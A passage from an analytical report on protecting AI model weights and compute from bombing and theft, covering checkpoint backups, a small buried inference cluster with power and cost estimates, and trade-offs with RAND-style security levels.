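Checkpoints survive easily in a vault, but the owner needs another large cluster to use them. Tao and colleagues designed their checkpoints so that a run can resume on a different number or arrangement of GPUs. They also trained a model with 1.2 trillion weights on 512 GPUs, so even a small cluster can hold a model of that size. At the same speed per chip, however, 512 GPUs would take 781 days to do what the 400,000-GPU cluster does in one day.

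A company with a second large site could load the checkpoint there and lose only hours of training, but a company whose only cluster was destroyed would have nowhere to finish training its model.

### A buried cluster for a finished model

Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. Each server in the Korean cluster has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, about 1.5 TB in total. Two of these servers could hold a trillion weights at 16 bits each and have about 1 TB left for the text the model is working on. At 8 bits per weight, one server could hold them all, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

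The table uses two servers per copy and Abilene's ratio of power to chips. It scales the other quantities from the example cluster.

| | One copy | 100 copies | 250 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Power drawn | 40 kW | 3.9 MW | 10 MW |
| Water to absorb one day's heat, warming by 30°C | 27 m³ | 2,700 m³ | 6,900 m³ |
| Diesel for 30 days | 7 m³ | 710 m³ | 1,800 m³ |

The largest version has 1% of the example cluster's chips and would fit in a single hall at Lefdal. Cheyenne Mountain's generators could power it. Built above ground, it would cost about $410 million at the example cluster's prices. If burial doubled the cost of the building, power and cooling, the total would be about $540 million.

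A site that runs the model for users needs a connection to them, whereas a training run can continue without one. Text needs little bandwidth. If 100 copies of the model each handled 50 conversations at once, and each conversation produced 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the site would send out 8 megabits a second. A radio or satellite link could carry that if an attacker cut the fiber.

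RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites built only to run trained models and recommends them for national security and emergency response. They would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, to make theft and tampering harder. The design is meant to defeat spies and hackers, but its limited connections and fixed software would also suit a small bunker.

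A rival could still stop a training run by bombing the large cluster on the surface. The owner could keep using the last finished model but could not train its successor on the small cluster's 4,000 GPUs, which would need 100 days to do each day of the originally scheduled work. The small cluster is therefore more useful to a government that already depends on a model than to a company racing to build the next one.

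### Protection from bombs and protection from theft

Most published work on securing AI models deals with theft. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights and leaves their availability to other research. Theft is a reasonable first concern because training a leading model had already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024, while a thief with the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) is more relevant to hardening, since it calls the continuity of computing a national security priority and includes physical attack among the dangers.

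RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. The levels don't measure resistance to explosives.

Protecting weights from theft can conflict with protecting them from bombs. RAND advises keeping the weights in a small number of closely watched places, whereas the best protection from bombs is to keep copies far apart. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed in an attack and a 1% chance a year of being stolen, keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing the model in an attack from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the yearly chance of theft from 1% to about 3%.

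Encrypting the extra copies reduces the added risk of theft, but then the owner must also protect the key. If the only key burned in the computing hall, the copies in the vault would be useless. The owner could split the key among five people in different cities, so that any three could decrypt the copies. However, RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for keys that nobody can recover by another route, and a split key might count as such a route.

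*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, includes availability among its aims but also requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights. If the limit were about half a megabit per second, so that 2 TB of weights took a year to leave, a 14 TB checkpoint would take seven years. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. A courier carrying one checkpoint to a distant vault each day would match a 1.3 Gbit/s link, but every trip would give a thief another opportunity.

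Knowledge of how to train the model is spread among many people and places, so it is likely to survive a bombing. In a later report on algorithmic insights, RAND finds that this spread also makes the knowledge harder to protect from theft than weights.

A vault deep under the campus might make frequent backups compatible with the draft standard. It could count as part of the same secure facility, so a short internal cable could carry a new checkpoint to it every hour. The vault would lie beneath a likely target, but a room of 60 cubic meters is much easier to put under thick rock than 37 halls. Its drives can hold data for months without power or cooling, so cutting the site's utilities would not erase them.
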